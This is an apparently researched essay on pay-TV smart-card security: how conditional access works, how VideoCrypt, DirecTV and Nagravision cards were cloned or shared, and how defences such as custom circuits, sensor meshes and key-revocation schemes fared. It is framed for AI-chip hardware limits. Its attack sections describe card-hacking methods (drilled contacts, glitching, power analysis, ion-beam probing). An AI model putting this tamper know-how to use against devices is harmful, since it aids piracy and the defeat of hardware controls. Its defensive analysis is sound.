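# Design features that kept later pay-TV access systems from being cloned, and what they offer for hardware limits on AI chips

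## How pay-TV encryption works and how early cards were cloned

Pay-television companies broadcast the same signal to everyone in range of the satellite, cable or transmitter, including people who have not paid. They therefore scramble the picture and sound so that only a receiver with the right key can restore them. A conditional access system is the combination of cryptography, cards, chips and messages that lets only paying subscribers decrypt the broadcast. Its main purpose is to enforce payment, but broadcasters also use it to keep programmes within the territory where they hold the rights.

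Many of these systems keep their secrets in a smart card, a plastic card containing a small computer, which the subscriber inserts into the receiver. Pirates defeated several of the early cards and sold copies openly, but some later systems ran for years without a public clone. The changes that came in between are also relevant to building limits into AI chips, because in both cases the device's owner may be the attacker.

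### From the broadcaster to the screen

Pay-TV engineers distinguish scrambling from encryption. *Functional model of a conditional access system* (European Broadcasting Union Project Group B/CA, 1995) uses "scrambling" for what is done to the picture and sound, and "encryption" for protecting the keys sent with them. Scrambling alone would not be enough, because anyone who obtained a descrambler could watch for ever. If the key keeps changing, the broadcaster can cut off a viewer by withholding new keys.

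That key is called the control word. In 1995 it was typically 60 bits long and lasted two to ten seconds. Roelse, of the access-system supplier Irdeto, put the usual lifetime at five to ten seconds in *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems* (2013).

The broadcaster's equipment scrambles a few seconds of programme with a randomly chosen key called a control word. It encrypts the control word under a longer-lived service key and puts the result into an entitlement control message (ECM), along with the conditions a viewer must meet to watch. The ECM is broadcast alongside the programme. A textbook chapter, *Scrambling and conditional access*, gives a rate of about one ECM every two seconds, so a viewer who has just changed channel waits only briefly.

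The receiver in the home picks the ECM out of the incoming stream and passes it to the card. According to *Java Card for PayTv Application* (2013), the card checks whether it holds the necessary right, decrypts the control word with its copy of the service key, and returns the control word to the receiver. A chip called the descrambler uses the control word to restore a few seconds of picture and sound. By the time those seconds have played, the next control word has arrived and the old one no longer works.

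The Digital Video Broadcasting project (DVB), which sets the standards most of these systems follow, fixed a common scrambling algorithm but left the rest, including message formats and card design, to each supplier. Cards from several suppliers can recover the same control word from the same broadcast. This suits competition, but it also means that a programme is only as well protected as the weakest card that can unlock it, however strong the others are.

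### Granting a subscription

The card in this example already held a service key and a right to watch. It received both in an entitlement management message (EMM), which travels the same one-way route but carries an address.

Suppose a viewer orders a film channel. The operator's subscriber management system, the database that sends out bills and holds the serial number of every card, records the order and passes an instruction to the system that writes the messages. That system puts the new right and the current service key into an EMM and encrypts it under a key belonging to this one card. Every receiver in the country may pick the message up, but only the addressed card can open it. The card stores what it finds, and from then on it can deal with the film channel's ECMs. If E<sub>K</sub>(x) stands for x encrypted under the key K, the two messages carry:

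- EMM: E<sub>card key</sub>(service key, rights)
- ECM: E<sub>service key</sub>(control word, conditions)

The consultancy Farncombe's *Towards a Replacement for the DVB Common Scrambling Algorithm* (2009) explains that the ECM specifies which authorisations a programme requires, while the EMM specifies which ones the subscriber has.

The operator repeats its EMMs because a receiver may be switched off when one is sent. In the EBU group's model, the operator sends a new message at once and then repeats it in a cycle until it expires. A message that enables a card may stay in the cycle for a month or so, while one that disables a card may stay there indefinitely, presumably because a lapsed customer would rather not receive it. The operator can also shut out cards by changing the service key. TV Technology's *Conditional access* says that operators typically change it every few months, and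 a card that misses the change can no longer decrypt the ECMs.

### Why everyone receives the same key

Every subscriber to a channel receives the same scrambled copy of each programme, so the same control word has to unscramble it for all of them. The broadcaster could in principle encrypt that control word separately for each card, but Roelse explains that the broadcast has too little room for a separate message to every receiver each time the control word changes. With ten million subscribers and a 64-bit control word that changes every ten seconds, the control words alone would take up 64 million bits a second for a single channel, several times what its picture and sound need. Operators therefore encrypt the control word once, under a service key that all the authorised cards share.

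One-way broadcasting also makes piracy hard for the operator to detect. A satellite receiver may have no channel back to the broadcaster, or only a telephone line that may carry very little data. A spokesman for DirecTV, the American satellite operator, told the Los Angeles Business Journal that its receivers sent back only billing information, so the company could not tell who was using a hacked card.

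The card was removable because an operator that cannot see its attackers or give each customer a different key needs some way to recover after a break. Nagra (2016), one of the large suppliers, says in a white paper that satellite broadcasters needed somewhere secure to store each subscriber's identity and entitlements, and that the smart card provided it. The EBU group added that replacing a detachable module is one way to recover from piracy, whereas systems that build the same functions into the receiver usually cannot be changed. This second point matters more for security. Engineers call it renewability, meaning that security can be restored after a break by replacing or updating part of the system.

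Replacing cards by post is slow and expensive, but a large operator can afford it. In 2002 DirecTV started sending out more than 15 million new cards over six months, its fourth generation since the service opened in 1994. According to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*, each card cost less than $10, and an executive put the total cost, including postage and customer support, at "several tens of millions of dollars".

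### Cloning and sharing

Pirates have two quite different ways to exploit such a system, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

Cloning means making a working substitute for a genuine card, or copying its secrets into other devices. TV Technology's *Cardless security brings battleground inside the chip* describes the usual method, in which an attacker buys a card legally, gets through its shielding and extracts the keys. This may take skill and expensive equipment, but the attacker needs to do it only once. A related attack alters the contents of a genuine card so that it treats every channel as paid for.

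In control word sharing, a subscriber uses a valid, unmodified card to decrypt control words and sends them in real time to other people's receivers. Those receivers already pick up the scrambled broadcast and lack only the control words needed to descramble it. A card that can't be copied offers no protection against this, because the subscriber's card is working as designed.

DVB's designers knew that the control word passed from card to descrambler unprotected. According to Farncombe, they thought this did not matter because a stolen control word would expire before a thief could use it elsewhere. Home internet connections made that assumption wrong, and by 2009 Farncombe was describing commercial services that sold streams of control words for a monthly fee. The consultancy was arguing for a new scrambling algorithm, and it acknowledged that its one priced example was unverified, so its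 warning of an imminent explosion deserves some caution. The weakness itself is not in doubt. Kuhn had already pointed out in *Some technical details about Videocrypt* (1996) that every receiver tuned to a VideoCrypt channel exchanged the same messages with its card, so one card's answers could serve a whole building by cable or a region by radio.

Both attacks are powerful because the cards are alike. In *Class Breaks*, the security writer Schneier uses the term "class break" for a flaw that defeats a whole class of systems at once, and gives door locks as an example. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a card that opens all of them, and can publish the method so that unskilled people can do the same. A secret shared by every card of one design makes the system vulnerable to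 this kind of failure.

### How the early cards fell

VideoCrypt, the system that British Sky Broadcasting (BSkyB) used, is a well-documented early case. Unlike a later DVB card, which decrypts each control word, a VideoCrypt card calculated it from a broadcast message using a secret function. According to Kuhn, outsiders had the secret functions of several stations by early 1993. Most of the stations used the same function and differed only in a 32-byte table of keys, so much of what the pirates learned about one channel applied to the next. They made working clone cards by programming the function into cheap general-purpose microcontrollers. Kuhn did not know whether somebody at the manufacturer had leaked the secrets or somebody outside had read them from a card. The difference matters for judging the hardware, because a leak would not be evidence of how well the chip resisted attack.

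BSkyB and its supplier first tried to detect the clones by their behaviour. The clone software was simpler than the genuine cards' software and reacted slightly differently to unusual messages, so the broadcaster could disable the clones over the air. But the pirates easily found and fixed each discrepancy. Issuing new cards worked much better. When BSkyB switched to a new secret function on 18 May 1994, and to another on 31 October 1995, all the clones stopped working.

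DirecTV had a similar experience, with more money at stake. Its first card, the F card, ran on an ordinary microcontroller without custom logic (circuits designed specifically for the card), and pirates soon had working substitutes. DirecTV and its card supplier NDS were suing alleged distributors by June 1996, about two years after the service opened and before the second generation of cards shipped. Next TV's *Court Awards $2M For DBS Piracy Damages* reports that a federal court in Seattle later ordered two defendants to pay $2.27 million over 227 counterfeit cards.

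The second generation, the H card, came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. DirecTV could rewrite the card's software by satellite to fix problems. But the card stored both its program and the subscriber's rights in rewritable memory, and flaws in the card let outsiders change them. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) recounts the four years that followed. DirecTV broadcast a program that searched the cards for altered code and damaged it. Pirates responded by making their cards read-only. DirecTV then sent small pieces of data to all the H cards and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them, which forced the pirates to accept the updates. After 63 updates, the pieces formed a complete program. DirecTV triggered it on 21 January 2001, and it wrote an endless loop into the card's write-once memory.

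The strike that night destroyed thousands of genuine cards that had been altered. The Register's account rests largely on people in the pirate trade, and DirecTV's spokesman would not confirm the strike, though he acknowledged that the company used such measures from time to time. Even by the pirates' account, the strike had limited success, because it reportedly did not affect those who used a personal computer to imitate a card, and hacked versions of the third-generation card were already on sale. DirecTV later confirmed, in Next TV's *Feds Indict 17 as Satellite Card Hackers*, that hackers had compromised both the second and third generations.

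### What Kuhn concluded

Markus Kuhn, a Cambridge computer scientist who had studied these cards closely, listed lessons in his slides *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*. The best known is his warning that pirates will reverse engineer any security chip, whether a custom chip or an ordinary microcontroller, within weeks if they see a million dollars of profit in it.

This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and he gave no data for the figure of weeks. It fits poorly with his own 1996 note, in which he wrote that pirates took a long time to recover the new function after each of BSkyB's card changes. The rule is more useful for its point about motive, that how long a chip resists attack depends partly on what breaking it would be worth.

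His other lessons follow from that. Designers should plan for recovery from the start, with key updates and replaceable modules. Deliberately obscure programming delays attackers by only a few days, so effort is better put into flexible key management. Operators need to monitor the pirate market continuously and take pirate devices apart. The smart cards of the day were unfit to hold global secrets, which expose every other card if they are extracted from one.

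Kuhn sketched an alternative to the global secret. The operator creates 300 keys in ten rows of thirty and gives each card one key from every row. If pirates read all the keys in 20 cards, the probability that they have any particular key is 1 − (29/30)<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.49. A genuine card needs replacing only if the pirates have all ten of its keys, which has a probability of about 0.49<sup>10</sup>, or 0.08%. The operator sends new session keys to the remaining cards, encrypted under keys the pirates lack. The scheme does not prevent control word sharing, however, because every card still obtains the same control word.

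Designers of later systems responded by putting custom logic in the card, pairing each card with a single receiver, and building key ladders into the receiver's chip. They also changed keys on a schedule, moved some secrets out of the card, and paid specialists to attack the systems before pirates could.

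## Which systems held up, for how long, and how that is known

Four widely used systems followed the early failures, and their records differ. Pirates defeated two successive versions of Nagravision at Dish Network, the American satellite operator. VideoGuard at Sky in Britain and DirecTV's fourth card are reputed to have gone years without a public clone. DigiCipher 2, used in North American cable and satellite boxes, lasted about two decades before a researcher announced he had broken it.

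A system "held up" if there is no record of anyone selling or publishing a working substitute. This is a weak test, because someone who breaks a card privately has no reason to announce it. The table rates evidence as strong if a court accepted it or a company admitted its own failure, fair if it comes from an independent researcher or a company's formal report to investors, and weak if it rests on press statements or a lack of reports.

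| System | In service from | Replacements | Known breaks | Latest dated evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGuard at Sky, Britain | 1998 | Supplier's policy was periodic replacement; dates at Sky not established | None in the "recent years" before mid-2008, according to the supplier | 2008 | Fair for those years, weak for the rest |
| DirecTV's fourth card | April 2002 | A fifth generation was in use by 2006 | No public clone on record | 2008, if the supplier's statement covers this card | Weak |
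| Nagravision, first version, at Dish | By 1998 | Dish replaced every card in 2004 and 2005 | Altered equipment, then widespread hacking from late 2002 | 2008 | Strong |
| Nagravision, second version, at Dish | 2004–2005 | Replacement more than half done by early 2009 | Software clones inside receivers | 2011 | Strong |
| Nagravision, third version, at Dish | Changeover due to finish in mid-2009 | Not established | Control word sharing; no public clone on record | 2009 for the changeover; later reports of sharing are undated | Weak |
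| DigiCipher 2 | 1990s | Upgrade slot never used | A researcher's break | December 2016 | Fair |

None of these dates reaches 2026, so they support no claim about how secure any of the four is today.

### VideoGuard and its supplier's word

The best-documented claim about VideoGuard's security comes from its maker, NDS. In its *Form 10-K* (2008), an annual report filed under American securities law, NDS Group told investors that its cards had not been compromised "in recent years". By then 90.3 million set-top boxes used VideoGuard, and Sky was among the largest customers.

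This statement deserves more weight than an advertisement because a company that misleads its investors can face legal action. The statement also included bad news. Because the cards were holding up, some customers had delayed or cut back their plans to replace them, and NDS expected to earn less. The company's accounts provide a rough check. NDS's fees could fall if somebody broke its system, and under some contracts it might have to bear the cost of new cards, yet its income from cards and security services rose by 17% that year, to $463 million. A break big enough to force a mass replacement would probably have shown up in those figures, though a few hundred clones passed between friends would not.

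The statement still leaves much uncertain. NDS did not define "compromise" and may not have counted control word sharing as one. "Recent years" has no starting date, so the phrase cannot be taken to cover Sky's whole decade with the system. NDS also customised its cards for each operator, so a general statement is weak evidence about any one operator's cards. News Corporation controlled NDS and owned about 39% of BSkyB, so it had little to gain from publicising a break.

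NDS was also not a neutral source. In October 2008, Judge David Carter of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California issued a permanent injunction against it in *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al*. He found that an NDS employee had received a competitor's signal without authorisation in November 2000 while testing pirate equipment. Carter wrote that both big American satellite operators, through their security suppliers, appeared to have acted unlawfully "to varying degrees" in the name of protecting their systems. This is a reason to want independent confirmation of the statement to investors, though it does not make the statement false.

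The same case shows why the lack of a public clone does little to show that nobody broke a system in private. Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* reports that witnesses confirmed NDS engineers in Haifa had reverse engineered satellite-TV smart cards. One of NDS's competitors could have done the same to VideoGuard without disclosing it.

### Who designed DirecTV's fourth card

DirecTV gave two accounts of who designed its fourth card in the same month. Its announcement, which appears in Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002), described "a joint design effort" by its own engineers and NDS. But a DirecTV spokesman, Bob Marsocci, told Next TV that DirecTV's engineers were largely responsible. Both accounts may be true, but DirecTV had a motive for stressing its own part, since it was then taking its access technology in-house under an option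 it had negotiated with NDS two years earlier.

DirecTV sued NDS in September 2002, and Marsocci told reporters that NDS was withholding technology DirecTV had already paid for (Los Angeles Times, *Suit Over Technology Filed by DirecTV*). NDS countersued. In a statement, it accused DirecTV of working secretly with a chip manufacturer for at least two years on a "knock-off" of NDS's latest card (TV Technology, *Bitter divorce escalates over conditional access tactics for satellite TV*). It also asked for an injunction to stop DirecTV and the manufacturer from making the new card (TV Technology, *NDS Sues DirecTV*).

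The knock-off NDS referred to could have been the fourth card or a successor that DirecTV intended to make without NDS. The successor fits better, because NDS said DirecTV was looking for an excuse to unveil the card, and DirecTV had been mailing the fourth card to customers since April. If so, NDS regarded the fourth card as its own design and the successor as the copy.

DirecTV and NDS suspended their litigation in August 2003, before a court had decided the case, and an NDS executive welcomed a settlement in Satellite Today's *NDS Still Hopeful For U.S. Deal* (2003). Their contract ended that month, according to NDS Group's *Form 10-K* (2005). In March 2004 they signed a new six-year contract, and NDS resumed shipping cards to DirecTV, according to informitv's *NDS reports results* (2004).

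It is therefore safest to call the fourth card a joint design, since nobody outside the two companies knows how much each contributed. The lesson depends on who did the work. NDS had supplied DirecTV from the start, through three generations of cards that pirates defeated. If NDS designed the fourth, a supplier learned from its failures. If DirecTV's engineers did most of the work, the improvement may instead owe something to the operator's years of fighting piracy.

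The evidence that the fourth card held up is weaker than the card's reputation suggests. DirecTV was NDS's largest customer in 2008, with 26.5% of its revenue, so NDS is unlikely to have overlooked a public break there. But a statement about "our smart cards" may not cover a card that DirecTV claimed as mostly its own. DirecTV had also moved to a fifth generation by 2006, according to an archived Wikipedia article, which is a weak source for the date. If that date is right, the fourth card was DirecTV's newest for at most about four years.

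### Two failures at Dish Network

The record at Dish is firmer, because the company had to explain its failures in public. In 2003, Dish's parent, EchoStar, and NagraStar, which supplied Dish's Nagravision cards, sued NDS, alleging that it had broken the card and leaked the results. Dish's chairman, Charlie Ergen, testified that his engineers had kept up with "hobbyist" hackers by sending signals that disabled altered equipment, until hacking instructions appeared online at the end of 2002. After that, he said in testimony covered by Next TV's *NDS, Dish Urged to Settle Up*, security was "hopelessly compromised", and Dish had to replace the cards in all its set-top boxes in 2004 and 2005.

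NDS's lawyers had an interest in dating the break earlier. According to Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates' Booty*, they argued that descriptions of weaknesses in Dish's system, including a "back door", had been online since 1998. They also pointed out that Dish had been disclosing piracy problems to investors since 1999. The two sides disagreed about when the card was broken and who was responsible, but both accepted that pirates had defeated it.

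The new cards did not last long either. In 2007, EchoStar sued a company selling receivers supposedly meant for free-to-air channels, which anyone may watch (*Echostar Satellite LLC et al v. ViewTech Inc et al*). An expert examined the receivers and found that each model contained more than one exact match of the proprietary code and data on Dish's smart card. The receivers did the card's job in software, so a buyer needed no card. Because the suit began between Dish's two card replacements, the copied material probably came from the second version of Nagravision.

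On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2008, DISH Network said it was more than halfway through moving customers to the third version and expected to finish around the middle of 2009. The second version had therefore been the operator's main defence for four or five years, and pirates had copied it for at least some of that time.

Later piracy does not appear to have relied on cloned cards. Prosecutors alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Puerto Rican Men Arrested Federal Charges Dish Network Services Piracy Scheme* that the defendants had put Dish's control words on an internet server to help others decrypt its programmes, which is control word sharing rather than cloning. Vondran Legal, a law firm that advises people accused by Dish and NagraStar, describes a similar market in *IPTV Law Essentials*. It mentions demands of up to $2.5 million against sellers of unlicensed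 internet television and of around $3,500 in some key-sharing cases. This pattern is consistent with pirates being unable to copy the third card, but also with their no longer needing to.

### DigiCipher 2

The main evidence that DigiCipher 2 held up comes from outside the industry. In a December 2016 talk, *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?*, the Canadian hacker Gerlinsky presented a successful attack on the system. He said that it had stayed secure since the 1990s "as far as I know".

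The boxes provide some evidence that cloning was not widespread. The manufacturer fitted older ones with a slot for a security upgrade card, but Gerlinsky reported that operators never used the slot and that newer boxes lacked it. Some boxes still in service were 15 years old and had their original security hardware. Widespread cloning would have given operators a strong reason to use the slot.

Chris Gerlinsky's attack let him watch anything on pay TV, according to Hackaday's *33C3 Chris Gerlinsky Cracks Pay TV* (2016). He put the cost of his microscope set-up at about $10,000, which a commercial pirate could easily afford. If one researcher could break the original chip with such equipment, its long survival may be due as much to a lack of serious attempts as to its strength. He studied only that chip and did not know whether later ones had better protection.

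### Other reasons why clones did not appear

Pirates had cheaper options than copying a card, at least in later years. Control word sharing and restreaming each need only a subscription and a server. Nagra conceded in 2014 that splitting the work between a card and a separate receiver chip had led to control word sharing (SatNews, 2014). Restreaming is simpler still, because someone with a valid subscription captures the decrypted programme and sends it over the internet to viewers who need neither a card nor a satellite receiver. TV Technology expected restreaming to overtake sharing as the main threat, just as sharing had overtaken cloning.

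This explains the 2010s well but the earlier years poorly. Large-scale sharing depends on home internet connections, which were uncommon when Sky launched its digital service in 1998 and still far from universal when DirecTV mailed out its fourth card in 2002. A card's survival in those early years is therefore better evidence of its strength than survival later. The third version of Nagravision lacks this early evidence because commercial sharing services already existed when Dish finished installing it.

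DirecTV may also have suffered less piracy partly because Dish, its weaker competitor, drew pirates away. Judge Carter described American satellite television as a market with two major competitors, and Dish's encryption was broken for much of the 2000s. A household that wanted free films in 2006 did not need a cloned DirecTV card if it could buy a receiver that decrypted Dish. This explanation is an inference from the timing.

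DigiCipher 2 gained some protection from not following the DVB standards used in most of the world. Gerlinsky found that few consumer tuners could receive its satellite signals, so a seller of modified free-to-air receivers would have needed different hardware to attack it.

Prosecution became more frightening. In April 2011, a judge ordered ViewTech's founder, Jung Kwak, to pay $214.9 million, according to Satellite Today's *EchoStar Dish Network Win Two Key Court Decisions in Ongoing Lawsuits* (2011). Kwak was already serving 18 months in prison. The law set damages of between $200 and $2,500 for each device, and ViewTech had sold more than a million, according to Advanced Television's *EchoStar*, so even the minimum rate came to more than $200 million. In another case, DISH Network won $51 million from a man who had posted piracy software online.

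Yet the same federal laws protected both DirecTV and Dish, and they did not stop ViewTech from selling its million receivers. Fear of prosecution therefore cannot by itself explain why Dish's second card had public clones while DirecTV's fourth apparently did not. It is a stronger alternative to card design as an explanation for why Dish's third card held up, because the largest judgments came after that card was in place.

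The last explanation is that operators replaced their cards before pirates had finished breaking them. DirecTV changed its cards three times in its first eight years and described this as a long-standing plan for "renewable security", although pirates had broken the earlier cards. In 2005, NDS listed periodic replacement and over-the-air countermeasures among its policies. Sky's record with VideoGuard may therefore combine the lifetimes of several cards, none of which had to last the whole time.

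NDS's 2008 report is some evidence against this. If customers were postponing replacements because the cards were still secure, some cards stayed in use longer than planned without a known break. DigiCipher 2 is stronger evidence, because its original chips stayed in people's homes for 15 years.

### Evidence that would separate these explanations

Survival times for individual cards would be more useful than survival times for brands. Calculating them would require the dates when each card first shipped, when the operator stopped accepting it and when the first working clone appeared, if there was one. A card that stayed in use for eight years would be better evidence of good design than four cards that lasted two years each. Operators and suppliers must hold most of these dates, but they have little incentive to release them. In Scientific American's *June 12 digital TV deadline approaches*,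 the analyst Mike Paxton said that pay-TV companies did not know exactly how much pirates took and did not want to advertise the problem.

A second test is what pirates do when card sharing stops working. If an operator ties each card to one receiver, the card's output is useless in any other, which ought to push pirates back towards cloning. If clones then appear, the card had gone uncloned only because sharing was easier. If none appear, and restreaming has not taken over, the card itself looks hard to clone.

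Comparing countries could help show whether card design or law enforcement prevented cloning. NDS supplied operators in several countries, including Britain, Italy, India, South Korea and Brazil. If the same chip went uncloned both where pirates are often prosecuted and where they rarely are, fear of the courts would not be the reason. The comparison would need care, because NDS used a variety of chips and customised its cards, and because people have less reason to steal a cheap subscription.

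The most persuasive evidence that a system held up would be records of well-funded attacks that failed, which would count for much more than a lack of reported breaks. Court files are the most likely place to find such records. Dish and NagraStar have sued many pirates, and sworn statements in those cases could show whether anyone paid for an attack on a particular card, how much it cost and how far it got.

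Independent laboratories could also attack a card under controlled conditions and publish the time, equipment and skill they needed. They would have to test the receiver too, because its security can fail even if the card is never cloned. The flaws later found in STMicroelectronics receiver chips are an example.

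## Making the card itself hard to copy

Anyone who extracted the software from DirecTV's first card had most of what they needed to clone it. Suppliers responded by moving part of the calculation into a custom circuit. The card's processor sends data from the ECM to this circuit and uses the result to obtain the control word. A pirate who copies the card's memory is still missing the circuit's step, and can only recover it by reverse-engineering the circuit from the chip.

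### What the custom circuit protected

DirecTV's second and third cards, the H and HU, both contained a circuit of this kind, usually called an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit). Pirates understood the cards' software well enough to emulate it on a personal computer. But Chris Gerlinsky recalled in his 2016 talk that these emulators still had to pass data through a genuine card, because the pirates had not reverse engineered the ASIC.

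Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* described a similar arrangement after DirecTV's January 2001 strike on hacked cards. The computer handled the satellite data, kept it from reaching the hacked card and masked the card's damaged parts. Each pirate viewer therefore needed a genuine card, which only DirecTV's supplier made. A software-only clone has no such limit, because extra copies cost almost nothing.

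The ASIC did not stop people from altering genuine cards. It performed the same calculation whether or not the subscriber had paid, while ordinary software checked a list of channels in rewritable memory. Anyone who changed the list or the check got correct control words from the unaltered ASIC.

*Tamper Resistance* (2020), a textbook chapter by the security engineer Ross Anderson, describes an earlier version of this weakness. In the first pay-TV cards with cryptographic hardware, a separate chip always calculated the key and passed it to the main processor, whose software then released or withheld it. Hackers tapped the wire between the two chips.

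Sky's series 10 card, introduced in 1995, had two chips of this kind. Kuhn's slides show how pirates drilled two one-millimetre holes in it, filled them with conductive silver ink to reach the internal wiring, and cut one of the card's connections with a knife. They could then control the genuine ASIC with their own processor, without the software that enforced the subscription.

In the next version, designers built the circuit into the main processor, which left no exposed wire. A further improvement is to withhold a channel's service key from the card of any subscriber who has not paid for that channel, so that altering the card's list of rights gains nothing. *Tamper Resistance — a Cautionary Note* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes early systems whose cards instead arrived with every channel enabled and relied on broadcast messages to switch off the unpaid ones. The card needed a higher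 voltage to record the change, and subscribers blocked that voltage by putting tape over one contact.

### What it cost to copy the circuit

Custom logic made copying slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999), in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, report that attackers had to reconstruct circuits of several thousand transistors before they could fully break the newer cards. Designers made this reconstruction easier by building the circuits from standard blocks, which an attacker can recognise under a microscope.

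According to Kuhn (2000), in *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7*, the algorithm in Sky's series 10 card never became public, so he could not update Season7, his own card-emulation program. But two commercial pirates, one in Ireland and one in Germany, independently reconstructed the algorithm. Specialists later broke the series 11 and 12 cards as well and chose not to publicise it. The absence of a public clone therefore did not mean that nobody had succeeded, at least for these cards.

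A commercial pirate could afford to have a card reverse engineered. In another chapter of the textbook, *Copyright and DRM*, Anderson reports that Chris Cary, a British pirate who sold forged Sky cards through an Irish front company, had paid a Canadian firm $105,000 to reverse engineer the design. Spread over 10,000 forged cards, that is about $10 each. By 2020, according to Anderson, Chinese laboratories charged 30 cents per gate (a basic logic element), or about $30,000 for a typical card chip of 100,000 gates. The customer could then run the whole circuit in a simulator without understanding it. The pirate would still have to extract the secret data from a card, but would pay for the circuit only once.

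Custom logic was most effective against hobbyists. Anderson says it left only a handful of laboratories capable of an attack. The industry hired or sponsored many of these laboratories, watched the others and took the main commercial pirates to court. Because these measures worked together, nobody can say how much custom logic alone would have reduced cloning.

### Protecting the processor

A pirate who can't copy a card's custom circuit may still be able to read its keys. Kömmerling and Kuhn distinguish invasive attacks, which open the chip and connect to its wiring, from non-invasive ones, which work from outside. Pirates often used both, taking one card apart in a laboratory and using what they learned to design a cheap non-invasive attack that worked within seconds on other cards of the same type.

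One such attack is the glitch, a brief disturbance of the card's clock or power supply that makes the processor carry out the wrong instruction. If the glitch disrupts a password check, the attacker may not need the password. Attackers can also measure the card's power use, which varies with the instruction and the data, and deduce the key from it.

Kömmerling and Kuhn proposed or recommended six protections based on their experience breaking cards. They gave no test results for a finished chip that combined them.

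| Protection | How it works | What it hinders | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random internal clock | Runs the processor at irregular intervals, on average at a quarter of the external clock's speed | Glitches and power measurements, which need exact timing | The chip must draw realistic power even while it waits |
| Random switching between tasks | Hardware chooses at each instruction which of several programs to advance | The same attacks, by mixing unrelated activity together | Needs a new processor design |
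| Slow-clock sensor | Resets the chip and clears its wiring if the clock pauses for about half a microsecond | Reading signals with an electron beam, which is easier at low speed | Attackers can cut it out unless the chip needs it to start |
| Destroying the test circuit | The manufacturer places it between chips on the wafer and saws through it | Using the factory test mode to copy the memory | Blowing a fuse is not enough, because attackers can reconnect it |
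| Restricted program counter | Forces a jump after at most 127 bytes of program | Making the processor step through its whole memory | Attackers may extend a software loop instead |
| Sensor mesh | Fine wires over the chip detect cuts and short circuits | Probing needles and laser cutters | An ion beam can drill between the wires |

The random clock complicates pay TV because the card has to deliver each control word on time. Kömmerling and Kuhn calculated that after 1,000 external clock cycles, the processor would have completed between 200 and 300 of its own, with a probability above 1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>. A designer can therefore allow for the slowest likely case and have the control word ready on time.

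The meshes in actual products were weaker in practice than in principle. On one STMicroelectronics chip, the data wiring extended a few micrometres beyond the mesh, where a needle could reach it. In some products, a broken mesh only set a warning flag, and the chip relied on software to erase the keys, which was of little use if the attacker had already disabled the software.

*Security Failures In Secure Devices* (Tarnovsky, 2008) describes how STMicroelectronics improved its meshes over four generations. An attacker could open the first without the chip detecting it. Breaking the second stopped the processor, and breaking the third or fourth erased the memory. Christopher Tarnovsky still concluded that hackers had compromised every standard secure chip made by then. He had spent ten years at NDS, where his work included reverse engineering and chip design, but his slides gave examples rather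 than a complete survey, and "standard" may exclude chips designed for a single operator.

A smart card also has no battery. Larger security modules can keep their keys in powered memory and erase them when they detect tampering, but a card cannot respond while it is switched off, so an attacker can disable its tamper detection before applying power. For this reason, Kömmerling and Kuhn saw no really effective short-term protection against a careful attack with a focused ion beam, a tool that can both cut a chip's wiring and add to it. In 1999 such a machine cost just under half a million dollars, but an attacker could rent time on one for a few hundred dollars an hour.

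More recent techniques have made the memory easier to read. In 2016, according to Anderson, three researchers used a scanning electron microscope to read a security chip's stored data directly, with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits in 256K. Designers still have to work out how a system can survive losing some cards' keys.

### Limiting the damage from an opened card

Giving each card its own key avoids the class break that a shared secret allows, because the operator can cut off the card whose key appears in a clone. Sending a new shared key to everyone else is then hard. At about ten messages a second, the rate Anderson gives for older systems, ten million separate messages would take more than eleven days.

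Kuhn's scheme needs far fewer messages. It arranges 300 keys in ten rows of thirty, and each card holds one key from every row. As long as no card has been broken, the operator can reach every card by encrypting the new session key once under each of the thirty keys in a single row.

The 20 opened cards in Kuhn's example leave about 0.08% of genuine cards to replace, and the operator can reach the rest with about 152 messages, one for each key the pirates lack. More generally, the chance that C opened cards all lack a particular key is (29/30)<sup>C</sup>. The share of genuine cards to replace is therefore (1 − (29/30)<sup>C</sup>)<sup>10</sup>, which gives these results:

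| Cards opened | Keys still safe, out of 300 | Genuine cards to replace | Number in a system of ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 253 | under 0.000001% | probably none |
| 10 | 214 | 0.0004% | 39 |
| 20 | 152 | 0.08% | 8,400 |
| 30 | 108 | 1.1% | 112,000 |
| 50 | 55 | 13% | 1.3 million |
| 80 | 20 | 50% | 5 million |

The scheme works well for the first 20 opened cards and then deteriorates quickly. At DirecTV's 2002 price of just under $10 a card, replacements would cost up to $84,000 after pirates had opened 20 cards and up to $13 million after 50. Doubling each row from 30 keys to 60 would force pirates to open about 40 cards to do the damage that 20 did before, but a routine update would need 60 messages instead of 30.

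The calculation assumes that keys are assigned to cards at random and that the operator knows which keys the pirates have. The second assumption is weaker, because a pirate who has opened 20 cards can sell clones containing the keys of only one and hold the other 19 in reserve. The operator would have to obtain clones and identify their keys each time the pirate switched to another card. Until it did, an opened card could keep receiving every new session key, which the pirate could pass on to customers.

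Eurocrypt, a European pay-TV system, could exclude individual cards more precisely. According to Anderson, its keys formed a branching tree, with a master key at the top and one subscriber's key at the end of each branch. Each card held the keys on its own path to the top. To exclude a card, the operator sent a new master key encrypted with keys the card did not hold. The first message reached the half of subscribers on the other side of the tree, and further messages covered the smaller branches. Ten million subscribers need a tree with about 24 levels, and excluding one card took fewer than 50 messages.

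No genuine subscriber needed a new card in that case, which is an advantage over Kuhn's scheme. But the operator also had to replace the excluded card's group keys, and would need to resend the messages later for any receiver that was switched off at the time. Anderson adds that the operator still has to identify leaked keys and deal with clones that contain several of them.

### Secrecy or public review

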